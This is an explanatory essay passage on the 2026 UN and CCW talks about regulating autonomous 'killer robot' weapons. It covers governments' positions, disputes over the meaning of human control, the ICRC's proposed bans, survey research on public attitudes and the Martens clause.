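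Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States had already suggested a five-year process to produce a non-binding instrument, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted the work finished in one year.

Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported regulation and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* had reported beforehand that Russia was fighting over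 procedure to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, cites diplomats who said the American delegates had instead looked for wording that everyone could accept.

The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the members told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. This account comes from the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was "still open". But the experts need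 consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a treaty in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

Reports differ on how many countries wanted binding rules, with The News International giving nearly 100 and Antena 3 more than 100. Antena 3 also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but elsewhere it says European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. France had said in September that it could accept negotiations on "a future instrument". Diplomats use "instrument" for both treaties and voluntary declarations, so a government can support negotiations without saying which it wants.

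The counts of 163 states in New York and about 100 in Geneva come from bodies with different memberships, so the difference does not mean that 63 governments changed their minds within a month. All 193 UN members can vote in the First Committee, and 163 is 84 per cent of them. If the roughly 100 countries in Geneva were all CCW members, they made up 78 per cent of the CCW's membership. Some states that voted in New York had no say in Geneva. Antena 3 reports that Egypt's delegation shouted at the president on the last day, after the conference excluded several non-members from the negotiations.

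The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021. Doing so would end the veto, but the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, and those most likely to stay out include the ones building the weapons. In September even South Africa, which wanted a mandate to negotiate, warned against moving the talks elsewhere.

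### Morality, law, accidents and security

After voting for the 2023 resolution, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The committee also heard that an algorithm might be able to determine what is legal but never what is ethical. This moral objection applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake, because it does not depend on the machine getting the law wrong.

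By 2021, 40 states had called for new law, including the Holy See. The Straits Times reports that Pope Leo XIV has since warned against giving machines power over life and death. The Holy See belongs to the CCW, but it is not one of the 163 because it is only an observer at the UN and cannot vote there.

Most governments combine moral and practical objections to autonomous weapons. The best recent evidence is the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the conference. Austria said that humans "must always remain in control" and wanted a protocol to separate "the acceptable and the unacceptable", which sounds like a moral position. It also wanted legal clarity, because it feared that countries would each interpret the law in their own way, and it spoke of preventing unintended consequences.

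Panama relied mainly on law. It wanted a new protocol with specific prohibitions, and regretted that the experts' report lacked elements that would protect the victims of war and promote compliance with the law. It also complained that the report left out "ethical considerations". If nearly all states rejected machine-decided killing on principle, the report they adopted together would probably reflect that objection, although under the consensus rule a single government could have insisted on removing it.

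Delegates seldom mentioned accidents directly, but much of their technical discussion was about preventing them, and gaps remained. France listed questions the experts had not settled, including how to test the weapons, how to review a weapon after someone modifies it, and how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission. The United States also wanted more work on modified weapons.

Campaigners state this worry more openly. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told Excélsior that people tolerate a technology's mistakes in everyday life, but that a mistake on a battlefield can be a matter of life and death.

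Some governments talked mostly about security. South Africa cited rising military spending and growing tension between states as reasons to negotiate now. India argued for caution, saying that countries "inhabit different security realities" and that nobody should stigmatise new technology. South Korea wanted all the major powers involved, and Japan wanted a balance between humanitarian and military concerns. China's short statement gave no view on whether machines should decide to kill. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French analyst, told Excélsior that China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, an ambiguity she considers deliberate.

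These statements show that some states object in principle to machines deciding to kill, but not that 163 do. They may also leave out some governments' moral objections, because the delegates had met to discuss what the experts should do next and had little reason to explain why killing by machine might be wrong. A government that mentioned only the law may also have a moral objection that it considers less useful in a negotiation, since Russia or the United States would find an appeal to existing law harder to dismiss.

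### Why governments vote for talks

Governments can support negotiations for very different reasons. A small country that could never afford a fleet of autonomous drones gives up nothing by supporting limits on them, and might gain protection from a richer neighbour. Another government may accept the weapons in principle but want common rules on testing. A government that thinks it is always wrong for a machine to decide to kill would probably also vote for negotiations, even if it expected the final treaty to permit many such killings.

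Governments also vote with their allies, or to avoid isolation. A vote in New York commits them to very little, because they can still object to each clause once negotiations begin.

A vote against a resolution is also hard to interpret. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that people keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. France, Britain, the United States and Russia were among the nine states that voted against it, and 44 abstained. Those nine votes are poor evidence that the states want a computer to start a nuclear war, because the resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which countries that rely on them may have been unwilling to endorse.

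Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons but endorses human control. Its delegate said in September that he did "not see any convincing arguments" for new restrictions and that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war, much as Arkin argues. He called human control an important part of complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. The American delegate praised the experts for explaining why "control and human judgment" are necessary for upholding the law. According to Antena 3, the United States also said at the November conference that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over these weapons that week.

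A government can sincerely endorse human control and still be free to do almost anything. Russia and Austria can both vote for a statement that people must stay in control. If each state chooses the form of control, Russia could count an officer's decision to send drones towards a city as sufficient, while Austria would presumably want more.

### "Context-appropriate human judgment and control"

The experts' draft called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase can cover very different weapons but doesn't specify who decides what a situation requires. A commander short of operators will probably consider less control appropriate than a judge would after a disaster. The agreed elements address how people exercise control, but Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying it. In September several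 delegates referred to "control and human judgment", so the agreed text may no longer include "context-appropriate".

People who object to machines deciding to kill face a bigger difficulty, because the experts define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks its targets without an operator intervening. If human control meant that a person had to choose each target, requiring it would ban every autonomous weapon. States that agreed to regulate these weapons must therefore have meant a weaker kind of control. Italy's delegate made this explicit, saying that people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". An officer who limits a drone's search to one valley for an hour controls it indirectly, even though the drone picks the target.

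Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the experts, described human control as a requirement meant to ensure compliance with the laws of war. If a machine could be shown to comply more reliably than an officer does, this legal reason for involving the officer would weaken, but Egypt's objection would not.

The agreed elements deal with malfunctions more directly. According to in den Bosch, they include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The requirement would rule out sending a drone into a city if nobody knew how its software handled crowds, but it would not reveal a flaw that everyone had overlooked.

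### The two bans that the Red Cross wants

The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people. The first ban mainly addresses the harm a malfunction can do, and the second mainly addresses the objection to machines deciding to kill, but neither deals with its problem completely.

Excélsior describes unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control. One example is a drone that keeps learning after launch and might start treating a new kind of vehicle as a target. A commander could not judge in advance whether its attacks would be lawful. The ban on these weapons is meant to prevent accidents and uphold the legal duty to limit an attack's effects. It does not depend on whether a machine should decide to kill, since a remotely piloted drone with erratic controls would be objectionable for the same reason.

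A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons could miss a dangerous weapon that seems predictable. For example, if a drone had passed 30,000 trials, nobody would class it as unpredictable until it attacked a type of airport radar that no trial had included.

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict all others. For hidden flaws of this kind, the restrictions may matter more than the ban if they limit the area each weapon can operate in and the ammunition it carries. States would also have to limit the number of weapons, because a thousand weapons with the same flaw could each stay within those limits and together destroy a thousand wrong targets.

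The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people comes closer to addressing the moral objection. Someone who thinks it violates human dignity to reduce a person to a pattern of heat or movement would want these weapons banned however accurate they are. The ban would also protect soldiers who are trying to surrender and bystanders whom the software mistakes for soldiers.

Anews reports that the UN human rights office also fears that armed groups and criminal organisations will increasingly get hold of weapons that target people unless states prohibit these weapons. Better recognition software would make this security problem worse, because an assassin would want a weapon that reliably found the right person.

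But a ban on targeting people would still permit many machine-decided kills. If an autonomous weapon picks out a tank and destroys it, the crew of four dies, and no person chose that tank. The ICRC can defend the distinction on legal grounds, because a tank is a military object and its crew can be lawfully attacked inside it, whereas a person on foot may be a civilian. For someone who believes that a human must decide every death, the ban is a compromise, because it still allows autonomous weapons to kill people inside vehicles.

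A ban on weapons that target people might not apply to the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia if its software was searching for propane tanks, as Ukrainian investigators think. The ICRC's separate proposal to limit autonomous weapons to plainly military objects would cover it. Neither proposal would have applied to Lavender, which is not a weapon.

### Would people accept a safer machine?

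Governments vote for so many different reasons that surveys may be a better way to learn whether people object to machines deciding to kill or only to machines making mistakes. An ordinary poll doesn't help much, because someone who opposes "killer robots" may be imagining robots that are out of control. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same scenario. One group might read that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. If that group is more willing to use the machine than the others are, the difference shows how much accuracy matters to people.

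Horowitz ran two experiments with Americans for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Earlier polls had found widespread opposition, but he thought they had asked about the weapons without giving any context. His respondents became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They also became much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops. A good part of the opposition therefore came from a judgment that the benefits were too small.

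In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka surveyed a large sample of Americans to examine three possible reasons for opposing autonomous weapons: accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the autonomous weapon was more or less prone to error than one operated by a person. The researchers found only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

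This suggests that fear of accidents explains more of the public's opposition than the dignity argument does, at least in the United States. It does not show that the moral objection is rare. People may have trouble separating the two concerns in a questionnaire, and someone who has never heard the dignity argument may still feel that something is wrong with a machine choosing whom to kill.

It is difficult to say how much opposition is moral, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers ask people to choose between a drone flown by a pilot and an autonomous drone for the same mission. If the researchers say that both hit the wrong target equally often, 70 per cent prefer the pilot. If they say that the autonomous drone does so half as often, 45 per cent still prefer the pilot, so the safety advantage has changed the answers of about 25 people in every hundred.

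The remaining 45 per cent do not all have a moral objection. Some will not believe the claim about accuracy, since an actual army could make it without good evidence. Others may doubt that anyone would be punished for a mistake, or fear that an enemy would copy the weapon. Some of the 25 who switched may still think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, but think that halving the number of mistakes matters more, like the uncertain minister who permits the weapons because they save enough lives. The share of people with a moral objection could therefore be higher or lower than 45 per cent.

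Researchers could learn more by asking people to choose between a human pilot and an autonomous drone, and increasing the drone's safety advantage with each question. Someone who switches to the drone when it makes 10 per cent fewer mistakes has at most a weak objection to machines deciding to kill. Someone who still prefers the pilot when the drone makes a tenth as many mistakes, and says they believe the figure, probably objects to something other than its accuracy. Researchers could then ask about a drone whose owner accepted full legal responsibility, which would help separate objections about dignity from objections about accountability.

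Any such result would still reflect opinions about hypothetical weapons. An American reading about a foreign battlefield may weigh the risks differently from someone who lives there, and news of a school bus destroyed by mistake could change opinions more than any description in a questionnaire.

### Public conscience and the Martens clause

Public opinion may also have legal weight. In 1899 the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed a clause for a treaty on the laws of war, to cover situations the treaty did not. In those situations, people remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Later treaties repeat the clause in slightly different words, and the CCW includes it in its preamble.

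Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that if the public conscience rejects machines that decide to kill, the Martens Clause makes using them unlawful even without a new treaty. The clause seems suited to such cases because weapons often develop faster than treaties. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology.

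Lawyers disagree about what the clause can do by itself. The cautious reading is only that a weapon is not lawful just because no specific rule bans it, since general rules such as the ban on attacking civilians still apply. The bolder reading is that humanity and public conscience can make a weapon illegal even when it complies with every other rule. The 1996 opinion gives the bolder reading little support. Many people had campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, yet the court could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence.

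Even on the bolder reading, someone has to establish what the public conscience requires. Polls are an obvious source because they gather the views of ordinary people and not only diplomats, and a large majority in many countries would be hard to dismiss. But "conscience" suggests a settled moral judgment. Horowitz's results suggest that some people who oppose a weapon would accept it after hearing that an enemy has one, so their initial opposition may have been a reaction to the question.

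A defender of the polls can fairly reply that people often abandon their principles when they are frightened, which is exactly when law needs to restrain them. Support for torture might rise after a terrorist attack, but nobody would conclude that torture had become compatible with the public conscience. If so, counting opinions cannot settle the matter either way, because we would have to decide which opinions express conscience and which express fear, and we could do that only by judging the reasons behind them.

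The error-rate experiments help show why people object to autonomous weapons. If most opponents would accept a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, they object to careless killing, which the law already forbids. Showing that public conscience forbids letting machines decide to kill would require evidence that people still object when they believe the machine is safer and have thought about the lives it might save. Surveys of Americans could not establish that for the rest of the world.

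The 163 votes come from every region, but they record what governments were willing to support. A government can vote for negotiations without consulting its public or having a moral view of its own. The votes would be better evidence of public conscience if the governments explained them as Egypt did, saying that a machine should not decide to kill even when it applies the law correctly.
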